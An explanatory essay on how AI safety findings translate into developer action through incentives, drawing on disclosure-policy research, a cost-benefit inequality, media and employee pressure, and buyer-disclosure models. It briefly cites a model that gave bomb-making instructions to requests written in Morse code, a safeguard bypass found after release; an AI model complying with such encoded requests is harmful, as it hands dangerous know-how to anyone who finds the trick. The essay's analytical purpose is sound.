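# How safety findings can change AI developers' behaviour through incentives

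## From a safety finding to a developer's decision

A safety finding is evidence that an artificial intelligence (AI) model, or the way a company builds or runs it, could cause harm. It can come from a test in which a model explains how to make a bomb, an audit that finds weak security, an accident report or an employee's warning. Developers, the companies that train AI models, sometimes respond by retraining a model, adding a safeguard or delaying a release, and sometimes do nothing.

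The quality of the evidence explains only part of the difference. The developer has to spend money and time on a fix, while other people may suffer much of the harm if the problem remains. A finding therefore changes what a developer does only if the developer already wants to fix the problem, or if someone makes it expensive not to. Customers can do that by leaving, courts by awarding damages, and regulators by imposing fines.

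For decades, governments have required restaurants, chemical plants, food companies and hospitals to publish facts about their own risks, and researchers have studied which of these organisations then changed their behaviour. Much of what follows draws on that research.

### Who holds the findings

The developer usually has a finding first, and often nobody else has it. According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026), most outside assessors work from public information and from products that anyone can use. This material rarely shows whether the company softened or withheld a bad result. When frontier developers, who train the most capable models, give outsiders more access, they usually do so under private contracts, and they can influence what the outsiders test, when they test it and what they publish. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal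 Deployments?* (2026), which covers models that companies run in-house, argues that developers may also be reluctant to share stress tests (deliberate attempts to defeat a safeguard) when the results suggest weak protection.

An outside tester sees far more when working inside the company. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) sets out how such arrangements could work. It assumes that the evaluators give the developer's staff their full findings before publishing anything, as METR, a research organisation that tests frontier models, did in its pilots. The evaluators could then publish a summary and keep editorial control over it. But the agreement could also contain an exit clause that lets the developer block publication of the findings. The public would then learn only what the engagement was for and when it took place, and only the developer could act on the findings.

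Regulators and inspectors also hold findings, which may go unread. Fung, Graham and Weil (2007) observe in *Full Disclosure*, a study of American disclosure laws, that most communities keep the results of restaurant hygiene inspections in government files. For AI, Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors (outside bodies that check a developer's safety claims against evidence) give their full reports to boards, executives and in some cases regulators, and publish a shortened version.

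Users find flaws that the developer's own tests missed. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) cites a system that reliably gave bomb-making instructions to anyone who asked in Morse code, a weakness discovered only after release. Employees know things that no test of a model can reveal, such as which results management received and what it did with them. Brundage and colleagues include staff interviews among the kinds of access that auditors need.

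*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) reports on a workshop where participants asked what protects a developer, an evaluator or a government body that discloses a danger before anyone has a remedy for it. They thought that without some protection from legal and reputational consequences, those who know of a danger may have strong reasons to keep quiet.

### The chain from finding to response

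Many proposals stop at disclosure, meaning making a finding known outside the company. Fung, Graham and Weil place disclosure closer to the start of what they call the "action cycle", the path from a disclosed fact to a changed practice. *The Political Economy of Transparency*, an earlier working paper by Fung, Weil and colleagues (2004), breaks the cycle into six parts: a disclosure rule exists; it obliges an organisation to give out new information; users take the information into account; they change what they do; the organisation notices and works out what the change means for it; and the organisation responds.

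No inspector produces safety findings about AI models on a schedule, so someone first has to produce the finding and others have to believe it. The finding then has to reach a party with power over the developer, and that party has to behave differently as a result. Then the developer has to notice and do something about the flaw.

Los Angeles County's restaurants show the cycle at its best. Since 1998, managers have had to post a letter grade from A to C in the window after each hygiene inspection. People trust the inspectors who produce the findings, and diners see the grade at the door, when they are deciding where to eat. If they walk away, the restaurant loses money that same evening. Early research that Fung, Graham and Weil cite found higher revenue for restaurants with good grades, lower revenue for those with a C, cleaner kitchens, and a significant drop in hospital admissions for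 food-borne illness.

Most disclosure laws have a gap, and for hospital errors it comes at the first step, detecting the error. In 1999 the US Institute of Medicine estimated that hospital errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 Americans a year, and several states tried to make hospitals report them. But according to Fung and colleagues, few people are present when an error occurs, the patient and even the doctor may be unaware of it, and it takes an expert to tell a mistake from bad luck. AI testing has a similar weakness. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, current tests cannot rule out that a model has a given harmful capability.

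Safety information can be published without changing what people do. American employers must post data sheets on the hazardous substances they use, but in one study workers understood only about 60 percent of what the sheets contained. Better writing would not have solved the whole problem, because many of these workers had little power to use the information. They could not easily change jobs or persuade a manager to buy a different solvent. Hospital report cards reach people who do have a choice, but most patients still ask their doctor and family instead.

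The last link matters most for AI developers and is easy to overlook. Fung, Graham and Weil argue that companies change their practices only if they think other people's reactions will affect their core goals, such as profit, market share or reputation. A polluting factory may respond to bad publicity or unhappy employees, but it has no reason to respond when the neighbours move away, because their departure does not affect those goals. A company can also misread the reaction, as when a cereal maker blames falling sales on a rival's advertising although shoppers have started to read the sugar content. And it can learn of the reaction too late. American law requires sixty days' notice of a large plant closure, but by then the company made the decision long ago and protest is unlikely to undo it. A test result that arrives in the week of a model's release could easily come too late to change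 the developer's decision.

Fung, Graham and Weil examined eight disclosure policies and judged that only two, corporate financial reporting and restaurant grades, had become a firm part of how the disclosing organisations made decisions. The ratings are their own, though they drew on a large body of evaluations. Harvard Kennedy School's *Does Transparency Improve Governance?* gives a more encouraging figure from a review by Fung and Kosack, 11 successes among 16 experiments. The two counts don't really conflict, because the experiments concerned transparency and development outcomes, and success was more likely where the later links were already in place, with consumers who had alternatives or officials who were willing to act.

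One break in the chain is enough to stop the effect, because each link depends on the one before it. The Journalist's Resource, summarising research on public services, states that a transparency scheme succeeds only if it sets off every step. If each of five links independently held four times out of five, the whole chain would hold about one time in three.

A company may act before anyone else does, simply because it expects others to react. American manufacturers promised drastic cuts in toxic emissions nearly a year before the first public figures on those emissions appeared, presumably because they could guess how the figures would look. A company may also respond without fixing the underlying problem. Some manufacturers seem to have replaced chemicals on the reporting list with unlisted ones that may have been more toxic. Fung and colleagues distinguish policies that change behaviour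 from policies that achieve their aims, and the same distinction applies to a developer who trains a model to pass one published test.

### What the developer weighs

At the end of the chain somebody in the company decides whether to fix the flaw. A simple inequality describes the choice. The developer acts if

B + pL > C

B is the developer's own benefit from the fix, which consists of a model that works better, fewer failures to clean up, and any value its leaders place on not hurting people. L is the loss that others would impose on the developer for ignoring the finding, and p is the chance that they would impose it. C is the cost of the fix, including the cost of delay. Lost sales count in B if customers leave because the product is worse, and in L if they leave because the press reported the finding.

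A finding can enter this calculation in two ways. An informational signal revises the developer's estimate of B without changing the consequences of ignoring the finding. An incentive-bearing signal is a finding that someone else has tied to a gain or loss for the developer, which raises p or L. The same test result can be either. It is informational if it stays private, but it becomes incentive-bearing if a contract obliges the tester to publish it or a law obliges the developer to report it, because disclosure changes the odds of a penalty even when the evidence is the same.

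Whether a developer fixes a flaw can depend on how likely it thinks outsiders are to find out. In an invented example, a developer discovers that its new model helps users plan a certain kind of fraud. Fixing the flaw would bring the developer benefits of its own worth $100m (B) and cost $600m (C), mostly from releasing the model three months late. If outsiders learned that the developer had known and shipped anyway, the damages, fines and lost contracts would come to $2bn (L). If the developer puts the chance of that (p) at 5%, pL is $100m and B + pL is $200m, which is less than C, so it ships without the fix. If it puts the chance at 30%, pL is $600m and B + pL is $700m, which is more than C, so it fixes the flaw.

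The two sides are equal when p is 25%, and the decision switches there. If p stayed at 5%, the decision would switch only if one of the other quantities changed enough. The loss L would have to exceed $10bn, five times the original figure, or the finding would have to persuade the developer that its own benefit from the fix was above $500m, also five times the original, or the fix would have to cost less than $200m. The last of these is plausible because most of C here comes from delay. If the developer had found the same flaw early in training, before setting a release date, it might well have fixed it without outside pressure.

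Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, explain why delay can weigh so heavily. A company that is first to market can gain customers who find it costly to switch, and can secure scarce hardware, data and researchers before competitors do. They are careful to add that the advantage may not exist. Latecomers can copy the leader's research and learn from its mistakes, and some scholars think that they often come out ahead. If so, C is smaller than a developer in a hurry believes. (Pressure from rivals can also push C up.)

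The inequality assumes that the developer treats a 5% chance of losing $2bn as equivalent to a certain loss of $100m, but many companies would pay extra to avoid the gamble. In *AI Governance through Markets*, Moreira Tomei, Jain and Franklin (2025) use a standard formula in which the value of an uncertain outcome is its average value minus λσ. Here σ is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the possible results spread around the average, and λ is how much the decision-maker dislikes uncertainty. In the invented case, with p at 5%, σ is about $436m, so the developer would fix the flaw if λ were above roughly 0.92, even though the original inequality favours shipping. Moreira Tomei and colleagues note that λ tends to be low during periods of AI hype, so developers may be least cautious when investment is growing most quickly.

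The developer also has to guess p. A technical standard or a pollution tax tells a company fairly precisely what is expected and what a failure will cost. Disclosure gives what Fung, Graham and Weil call an "ambiguous signal", because the consequences depend on how customers, investors and citizens react, and they may not react at all. A developer that has seen several bad findings pass without consequence will reasonably estimate a low p for the next one.

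### Costs that fall on outsiders

An external cost is harm that falls on people other than the developer and its customers. Because those people take no part in the sale, the price doesn't reflect the harm. Askell and colleagues give the example of a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles over a possible brake fault. Buyers want good brakes and may pay more for them, but a car that fails to stop can also hit a pedestrian, who had no say in what the buyer paid or how much the manufacturer spent on the brakes.

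This is why B is smaller than the benefit to society. Suppose the invented developer's fix would also spare fraud victims $1.5bn in expected losses. The fix would then have a total benefit of $1.6bn and cost $600m, so it is clearly worthwhile for society. But the developer's own share of the benefit is only $100m, so with p at 5% it ships without the fix, which is the correct decision given its own costs and benefits.

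The term pL can bring the outsiders' losses into the developer's calculation. It does not have to equal those losses to change this decision, since a 30% chance of paying $2bn was enough. It would not be enough in every case. If the fix had cost $1bn, the developer would still have shipped at p = 30%, because the left side would have been only $700m, even though society would still have gained from the repair.

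This approach works poorly for some AI harms. Askell and colleagues mention the loss of trust in online sources, which has so many causes and affects so many people, each only slightly, that it would be hard to hold any one company responsible. For such a harm, p is close to zero. People not yet born cannot penalise a company either. A disaster may also cause more harm than the company can pay for. Beyond that point, L stops rising as the harm grows, so a rational developer will give too little weight to the outcomes that frighten people most.

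Moreira Tomei and colleagues describe AI risk as a market failure because market prices do not reflect the harm to outsiders, and firms often cannot measure even the risk to themselves. They suggest that insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence could put a price on some of these risks, but they do not claim that market forces would be enough.

### Whether information alone is enough

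So far it may seem that an informational signal is a feeble thing. There is a respectable case that it is not.

A company that cares only about profit is "clearly an abstraction", Askell and colleagues write. People run companies, invest in them and work for them, and employees at technology companies have shown that they care how their products affect others. All three authors worked at OpenAI when they wrote this, which gave them an inside view and perhaps also an interest in the conclusion. For most of their analysis, they still assume that companies care only about profit, as a worst case. They also warn that this assumption can be self-fulfilling, because a company that everyone treats as a pure profit-seeker may come to behave like one.

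A developer may also act on a safety finding without any goodwill, because many safety flaws are also product flaws. If its model writes buggy code or gives false medical information, those faults will annoy paying customers, so the developer has reason to fix them without a regulator telling it to. It may not have known about them before. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks, the kind of software behind modern AI, are hard to interpret, so an overconfident developer can underinvest in safety by mistake. A safety finding directly corrects this mistake by showing the developer a flaw it had missed.

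Sometimes putting existing information in front of the right person is enough. When American law began to require chief executives to sign their companies' reports on toxic emissions, some told researchers that they had looked at the total and responded to it for the first time. The public reaction to emissions data was diffuse and hard for companies to interpret, but the signing requirement made someone with authority look at the total. This evidence deserves limited weight because it comes from a handful of executives describing their own conduct, but it fits the idea that large organisations ignore some problems through inattention rather than calculation.

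Critics of the AI industry reply that good intentions at the frontier cannot last, because only profit-maximisers stay there. Training the most capable models takes enormous sums and vast computing power, and the investors and cloud companies who supply these expect a return. If a developer repeatedly gives up revenue for safety, beyond what protects its own business, its backers can move their funding and computing power to a competitor that does not. Even if nobody in the company is cynical, it must then either behave like everyone else or fall behind. In both cases, the frontier is left to companies for which B contains very little besides profit.

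Proponents of this view often cite OpenAI's board, which dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in 2023 and took him back within days, when Microsoft, the company's main backer, was ready to hire its staff. The episode shows that formal authority may be of little use against the people who supply the money and the talent. It is weaker evidence about safety findings, because the dispute was over who should run the company, and no one had asked the board to choose between fixing a known flaw and releasing a model.

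The argument from selection also does not rule out every safety fix. Investors do not inspect every engineering decision, and they will not move to a competitor over a fix that takes a week and costs a few million dollars, so a developer whose staff want to make that fix can make it. A developer that maximises profit has reason to fix flaws that spoil its product. Selection works against expensive fixes for flaws that hurt only outsiders. The Morse-code weakness is roughly of this type, since a customer who uses a model to draft letters loses nothing if it will also explain bombs to someone else, although the weakness may have been cheap to repair.

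The two sides therefore disagree about how much conscience can add to B in the inequality. With a 5% chance of being caught, the invented developer would need to value the fix at more than $500m, when its business case for it is $100m. Leaders who care might well sacrifice $10m or $20m. It seems unlikely that many would sacrifice $400m, and do it again with the next model, while their backers watched, though that is a judgement rather than a measurement. Cases in which a developer paid heavily to remove a danger to outsiders while nobody outside knew of it could settle the matter, but those are the cases outsiders are least likely to hear about.

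Microsoft's position on facial recognition, which Askell and colleagues discuss, falls somewhere between the two camps. The company warned in 2018 that governments and others could use the technology to invade privacy or suppress political speech, so it already knew of the risk. Rather than wait for the market, it asked for regulation that would require companies to invest in safeguards. Askell and colleagues explain the request by noting that safeguards may cost a company more than they bring in when no law prevents misuse and no court will hold the maker liable, even if the company would prefer to build them. A developer in that position already believes the finding, but p and L are too small to justify the cost of acting on it.

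## Reputation: rankings, press and employees

Bad publicity can give a developer a reason to act on a finding even when no law or contract requires a response. A critical headline or a low ranking harms the developer only if people act on it. Users may switch to another company's model or organise a boycott, researchers may turn down a job offer or leave, and politicians may start asking questions that lead to a new law. In the inequality, publicity raises p, the chance that these people impose the loss L.

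Press coverage has led technology companies to make some quick corrections. *Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) describes three. In 2024 Google's AI search summaries suggested putting glue in pizza sauce, and Google adjusted the feature after the answer spread through social media and then newspapers. Apple apologised and began asking users for permission after the Guardian reported in 2019 that contractors were listening to private Siri recordings. After Vox revealed that OpenAI's contracts stopped departing employees from criticising the company, OpenAI removed those clauses. These corrections probably cost little relative to the companies' revenues, so even a small expected loss from bad press could have been enough to prompt them. The examples also leave out cases where the press reported a flaw and the company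 didn't fix it.

### What press releases did for workplace safety

The best measurement of what publicly naming offenders does comes from American workplaces. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) inspects them and fines employers who break the rules. By 2009, all its regional offices were sending a release to the local and trade press whenever a penalty reached a threshold of $40,000 or $45,000, depending on the region. *Regulation by Shaming* (Johnson, 2020) used this threshold as a natural experiment. Employers with penalties just above and just below it differ little, except that OSHA is much more likely to publicise the penalties above it. Johnson then looked at what inspectors later found at other facilities in the same area and industry.

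According to the American Economic Association's *Regulation by shaming* (2020), a summary of the study, a press release about one company's violations led to 73 percent fewer violations at other companies within about three miles, while an ordinary inspection typically leads to 48 percent fewer at the inspected facility. Johnson calculates that OSHA would need 210 extra inspections to get the same improvement as from one press release. Injuries also fell after the press releases.

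The effect did not fade quickly. The online appendix to *Regulation by Shaming* compares the neighbours of employers above and below the threshold, whether or not OSHA issued a release. Inspectors found 0.42 fewer violations at the neighbours of those above it in the first six months and 0.50 fewer in the third year, against an average of 2.29. Each estimate has a standard error of about 0.25, so exactly how the effect changed over time is uncertain.

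Employers seem to have feared their own workers more than the general public. Nearby facilities improved markedly where unions were strong, but not at all where unions were weak. Johnson (2022), presenting the same study, adds that the effect was larger in areas with robust local newspapers. He explains that workers can use the publicity to argue for improvements when a union gives them the power to do so.

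Applying the figure of 210 inspections to AI would be a mistake. OSHA's releases announced fines for breaking the law, so a nearby employer could learn from them that it might be fined as well as embarrassed. Workplace hazards injure the same workers who do the bargaining, whereas most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on people outside the company. And one release could reach many employers who had never thought about an inspection, while the few frontier developers already follow each other's troubles closely. The result about unions carries over better, because it concerns the conditions under which publicity works at all.

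### Face-analysis companies before and after an audit

Researchers have also named AI companies and measured what followed. In 2018 an audit called Gender Shades tested commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. It named IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii, whose systems made far more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

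All three named companies released new versions within seven months. Their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points, and their overall error rates by between 5.7 and 8.3 points. Two companies that the audit had not named did much worse, with Amazon's system misjudging 31.4 percent of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5 percent.

The sample was only five companies, and they were not assigned at random. Raji and Buolamwini also had no earlier measurements for Amazon and Kairos, so both may have been improving too, from a worse start. But Amazon's later conduct supports the idea that naming mattered. According to *Saving Face* (2020), a study of the ethics of such audits, Amazon also released an updated system after its audit results were published.

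*Saving Face* also found that Amazon and Microsoft had their smallest gaps between groups in gender classification, the task on which auditors had publicly tested them. Public audits may therefore lead companies to repair only what the auditors measure. The companies also had a commercial reason to make this repair, since a system that misjudges fewer faces is a better product. They therefore needed less pressure from being publicly named than they would have needed to fix a flaw that harms only outsiders.

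### The record of AI rankings

Rankings are meant to put the same pressure on a whole industry, year after year. The oldest regular one is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and other universities started in 2023. Foundation models are large general-purpose models that companies build other products on. A developer gets one point for each of 100 facts it makes public, such as the data it trained on, its risk tests and its procedure for reporting incidents. At the launch, one of the index's creators said in Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index* that he hoped the comparison would motivate companies to improve.

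| Edition | Companies | Average score | Top score | Basis of the scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | 10 | 37 | 54 | Public information |
| May 2024 | 14 | 58 | 85 | Companies' own reports, on the same 100 indicators |
| December 2025 | 13 | 40 | 95 | New and stricter indicators; company reports, or researchers' own searches for six companies |

The index clearly caused some of the rise in 2024. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) explains that the researchers asked companies to write reports for the index, and that these disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators per company. Some of this information was easy to disclose. For example, several companies gained points by clarifying that they used no human labour to create training data. A company can also tell the public more about its models without making them any safer.

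The fall in 2025 is harder to interpret, because the researchers changed the indicators and added new companies. Two of these, xAI and Midjourney, scored 14. Most returning companies' scores also fell. Amazon lost 2 points, Anthropic 5, Google 6, OpenAI 14, Meta 29 and Mistral 37. Stricter criteria could explain the small losses, but some companies also stopped disclosing some information. In 2024, AI21 Labs reported the computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not, though it was among the top scorers in both years. Among the six companies that appear in all three editions, Meta had the best score in 2023 and the worst in 2025. If a low ranking did a company much harm, Meta would probably have defended its position.

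Wan and colleagues notice that the five companies they scored from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI), all ranked in the middle. They suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but gain little from being near the top. That is plausible, but five companies are too few to establish it. The three best scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, so customer demands may explain the scores more than embarrassment does. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* attributes the scores mainly to how much each company chooses to prioritise transparency, and finds little sign of an industry-wide incentive.

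The index may influence developers through legislation even where embarrassment has not worked. A legal duty to disclose would matter to a developer that ignores rankings. Wan and colleagues report that the 2023 edition influenced the transparency requirements in the European Union's AI Act and a bill in the US Congress, though they are describing the influence of their own project.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) aims at safety practices more directly, and its stated purpose is "creating reputational pressure". The institute is a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, seven outside reviewers graded nine companies in six areas, from risk assessment to information sharing. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind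 each got a C, and xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. Meta rose from sixth to fourth, while xAI dropped from fourth to seventh.

Few responses to the index are documented. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Mistral, which ranked last and releases models that anyone can download and modify, said the framework does not suit its way of developing models. Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek did not answer the institute's survey. Fortune (2025) reported that three of eight companies had not answered the survey for the previous edition. Staying silent is an easy way to deal with a ranking, but it would be risky if customers or recruits were watching the grades.

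Meta's rise in the index doesn't show that the index changed its behaviour, because a company also moves up when a rival does worse. Showing that would require evidence that Meta changed a practice because of an earlier grade. Rankings can also stay the same when companies all weaken their commitments. According to Axios, the reviewers found that the four highest-ranked companies, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development. The index made these changes more visible but did not prevent them.

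A high grade is also limited evidence that a product is safe. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores combine technical risk assessment with governance and transparency, and do not certify that any particular model performs safely.

### When press coverage can make safety pay

Correia da Fonseca and colleagues built a mathematical model to see when the press alone could get developers to make safe products. In their game, a developer makes either a safe product or an unsafe one, and the safe one costs more to make. Users gain from adopting a safe product, but adopting an unsafe one loses them more than a safe one would gain them. The developer gains from every adoption, whether the product is safe or unsafe.

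A user can adopt every AI system, adopt none, or follow a news source's recommendations. Good media investigate developers and are usually right, but users have to pay for them. Bad media are free, but their recommendations are no more accurate than a coin toss. Users and developers gradually copy whichever strategy has worked best.

The payoffs yield a simple condition for when safety pays. Let m be the share of users who follow good media, q the chance that good media are right, b the developer's gain from an adoption, and c the extra cost of safety. Good media send a user to a safe developer with probability q and to an unsafe one with probability 1 − q. The developer therefore earns more from the safe product if

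m(2q − 1)b > c

Users who follow bad media, adopt everything or adopt nothing do not appear in the condition, because they treat safe and unsafe developers alike. In one simulation, q is 0.9, b is 0.4 and c is 0.1, so about 31 percent of users must follow good media before developers benefit from being safe.

Whether users follow good media depends in turn on how many developers are safe. In the same simulation, a user gains 0.4 from a safe product, loses 0.8 from an unsafe one, and loses 0.05 by following the news. With these values, following good media is a user's best choice when between about 30 and 88 percent of developers are safe. Above that range, following the news loses users more than it saves them, so they do better by adopting every product, while below it they do better by adopting none.

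The media's effect on safety comes in cycles. Good media drive out unsafe products, and users then stop paying for news they no longer seem to need. Once fewer than 31 percent of users follow the news, developers earn more by dropping safety. Unsafe products then spread until users have a reason to pay for the news again. The cycle can break down if users give up on AI products altogether, because a safe developer then has the extra cost and no customers, so safety disappears too. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies, and 38.6 percent ended in this state. In a second version, with small populations who occasionally try a strategy at random, users and developers regularly escaped this state.

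The 38.6 percent is a share of the starting points on a grid, so it doesn't measure how likely a collapse is in the real world. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also leave out biased media and users who follow several sources. The most robust result seems to be that safe development needs both accurate media and a low enough extra cost. With good media at 90 percent accuracy, safe development broke down once its extra cost exceeded roughly 0.25, well over half of what an adoption was worth.

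The larger limitation of this game is that only users can be harmed, and they leave an unsafe developer to protect themselves. If the press reports a flaw that endangers only outsiders, like the Morse-code weakness, most customers have no selfish reason to leave, so the developer loses little. Pressure to prevent harm to outsiders has to come from people who care about something besides the product.

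### Employees

A developer's own staff are well placed to press it to act on safety findings. They often know more than the press does, and they are hard to replace. Frontier developers compete for a small number of experienced researchers, and a researcher who leaves may take valuable knowledge to a rival. Researchers with several job offers have some of the leverage that mattered in Johnson's study, even without a union.

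Most of OpenAI's employees used that leverage together in 2023, when they signed a letter threatening to follow Sam Altman to Microsoft. The threat helped bring him back as chief executive, but it is not evidence that staff would do the same over a safety finding.

Employees spoke out about safety in 2026. The open letter "Pacing the Frontier" appeared in July, and in September the researcher Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, warning that AI could kill all humans. Coxon reportedly left before his shares in the company had vested, or become fully his. Giving up money to deliver the warning makes it more credible, but it does not mean Anthropic would lose much by disagreeing.

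Measuring an effect on hiring would require knowing how many candidates turned down offers before and after such an event, or how much more a developer had to pay to attract them. Developers do not normally publish these figures. Policy changes are easier to see, but a change that follows a letter may already have been in preparation for months, or may have been prompted by an accident in the same period. Neither the letter nor the resignation is therefore evidence that employees changed a developer's decisions about safety.

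A resignation can even weaken the pressure inside a company, because if the most worried people leave, those who remain will on average be less inclined to argue for an expensive fix. Many of them also own shares, which gives them a reason to keep quiet about problems that could hurt the developer. The workers in Johnson's study had no such reason to keep quiet about a dangerous machine. The clearest change of policy in this area is OpenAI's removal of its clauses against criticism. It changed what former staff may say rather than how the company builds models, and whether they will speak also depends on legal protection for whistleblowers.

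### Whether pressure campaigns carry over

Campaigners in other fields choose a company, make a demand, and keep up petitions, protests and bad publicity until it gives in. Animal welfare groups have used this method to get most of the largest American and European food retailers and restaurant chains to promise to stop buying eggs from caged hens. By one count from a funder of such campaigns, 88 percent of the companies whose deadline had passed had kept the promise.

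A company gives in to a campaign when resisting would cost more than meeting the demand. Switching to cage-free eggs makes one ingredient somewhat more expensive, and a food company can calculate the total in advance. A developer that delays a model may lose customers and researchers to a rival for years, and nobody can predict how many. To sway the hypothetical developer described earlier, campaigners would have to threaten an expected loss of more than $500m, which few protests come close to doing.

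Competition could also make developers vulnerable to campaigns. If a three-month delay costs a company hundreds of millions of dollars, a campaign that disrupted its work for three months would cost it as much. But this depends on outsiders being able to cause that much disruption, and the egg campaigns don't show that they can. A campaign would be more likely to work through the company's staff, whose objections can slow a project.

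The demand also has to be specific. Anyone can check whether a restaurant chain buys cage-free eggs. A company asked to "make the model safe" can promise almost anything, and campaigners can't show that it broke its word until there is an agreed test and somebody to certify the result. This suggests that pressure campaigns will do best with narrow demands that cost a developer little, such as publishing a particular test result or letting an outside group test a model before release. A demand to pause development is specific enough, but meeting it would cost a developer far more than switching to cage-free eggs costs a restaurant chain.

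## Buyers: businesses, governments and consumers

Customers can penalise a developer by buying from someone else, without organising a campaign. If they also distrust any developer that keeps its test results private, they may be able to force developers to publish them. Economists worked out decades ago when this should happen.

### When silence counts as bad news

*The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) and *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) showed that a seller may reveal unflattering facts even when no law requires it, if buyers assume that a silent seller has something to hide.

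Suppose three developers offer a bank similar models. Each developer knows how often its own model fails, but the bank does not. If the bank knew, it would pay $100,000 a year for the safest model, $60,000 for the middle one and $20,000 for the worst. If no developer publishes its failure rate, the bank cannot tell the models apart and offers the average, $60,000, for each. The developer of the safest model can earn $40,000 more by publishing, so it does. The bank then lowers its offer for the other two models to their average, $40,000, which gives the middle developer a reason to publish as well. The last developer gets $20,000 whether it publishes or not.

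This works only if the bank can check what the developers publish, since otherwise the worst developer would claim to be the best. AI buyers can rarely check these claims, because even most professional assessors lack the access they would need.

Publishing must also be cheap. A test result costs little to print, but it may help attackers or be used as evidence in a lawsuit. If publishing cost each developer in the example $25,000, the safest would still publish and keep $75,000. The middle developer would keep only $35,000, less than the $40,000 it gets by not publishing, so both it and the worst developer would stay silent.

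Safety results can affect buyers' choices only if buyers understand them and notice when one is missing. A bank that has never heard of a particular test will not penalise a developer for leaving it out. Even a well-informed bank may be unable to tell whether a developer that reports no result did badly on the test or never ran it.

Finally, a safety finding affects what buyers choose only if they care about the risk it describes. A bank will pay for a model that makes fewer mistakes with its accounts, but it is much less willing to pay for safeguards that protect only outsiders.

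Developers' low scores in the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index fit this pessimistic reading. The scores would be hard to explain if buyers wanted all the information the index covers and penalised developers that didn't disclose it.

### Restaurant grades and water reports

Where the law forces disclosure, researchers can observe whether buyers respond. Jin and Leslie (2003), in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, estimate that hospital admissions for food-borne illness fell by about 20 percent after Los Angeles introduced restaurant hygiene grades.

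That result did not hold up when Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader repeated the analysis with better data in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019). The largest salmonella outbreak in the state's history had hit Southern California before the grades began, so illness was likely to fall afterwards anyway. The same method detected a drop in nearby counties that had not changed their restaurant grading. Diners may still have rewarded clean restaurants, but the best-known evidence that their choices made people healthier is no longer sound. AI buyers could likewise reward developers for better published scores without reducing harm.

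Evidence from drinking water is more encouraging. Since the late 1990s, American water suppliers have had to report each year on contaminants and violations, and the larger ones have had to mail the report to every customer. Bennear and Olmstead (2008), in *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, examined 517 suppliers in Massachusetts. Those that had to mail their reports cut total violations by 30 to 44 percent and the more serious health violations by 40 to 57 percent.

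Few of these customers could switch water companies. The suppliers probably responded to complaints and local politics, or their managers paid more attention once they had to put violations in writing. Customers who cannot leave may therefore still have some influence, but water suppliers answer to local voters in a way that AI developers do not.

### One provider and many competing firms

Many people use AI through another company's product, such as a travel agency's chatbot. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models this arrangement with one provider, which trains a model, and several competing firms that build products on it. When the chatbot gives a customer bad legal advice, the travel agency loses business or pays a fine, while the provider loses nothing directly.

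The game has four steps:

1. The provider decides how much safety training to do.
2. Each firm bargains with the provider over the fee for using the model.
3. Each firm decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The firms decide how much to produce, and compete for customers.

Let n be the amount of safety data that the provider uses and k the amount that a firm adds. Together they give the firm k + n^ρ units of effective training, where ρ is between 0 and 1 because the provider's general data suits the firm's task less well. A firm's cost per unit of output is

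a + b/(k + n^ρ)^β

Here a is the cost that would remain with a perfectly trained model, b is how expensive safety failures are, and β is how quickly extra data reduces them. A firm keeps adding data until the next piece costs more than it saves. If the provider has already done part of the work, the firm does only the rest.

Competition makes firms do more safety training than would maximise the industry's total profit. A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs, so it can expand and take sales from its rivals. The firm gains from those sales, but they are only a transfer within the industry. With five firms, moderately similar products (0.5 on Tsoy's scale from 0 to 1) and β equal to 1, Tsoy's formulas imply that each product gets about 53 percent more safety training than the level that maximises total profit.

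But the same five firms invest about 3 percent too little for society if one also counts what consumers gain from cheaper products. Neither benchmark directly includes the harm that accidents do to consumers, so the real shortfall could be larger.

The provider's incentive is weaker because, although firms will pay a higher fee for a safer model, bargaining leaves them with part of the gain. Under a subscription fee and equal bargaining power, the provider pays the full cost of its safety training and collects half the benefit. If ρ is 0.5 and the firms still add training of their own, the provider does only about a quarter of the training that would be best for the industry. The firms would gain by jointly paying the provider to do more, but each negotiates separately.

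In this case, the firms make up for the provider's underinvestment, so the final products are as safe as before, but several firms pay separately for work the provider could have done once. The provider's choice determines the final level of safety only when it does so much training that the firms add none.

Tsoy deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that more training data can steadily reduce. The firms in Tsoy's model want safety because accidents cost them money. If an AI model helped a stranger plan an attack and a travel agency using that model lost nothing, the agency would pay nothing to prevent such attacks.

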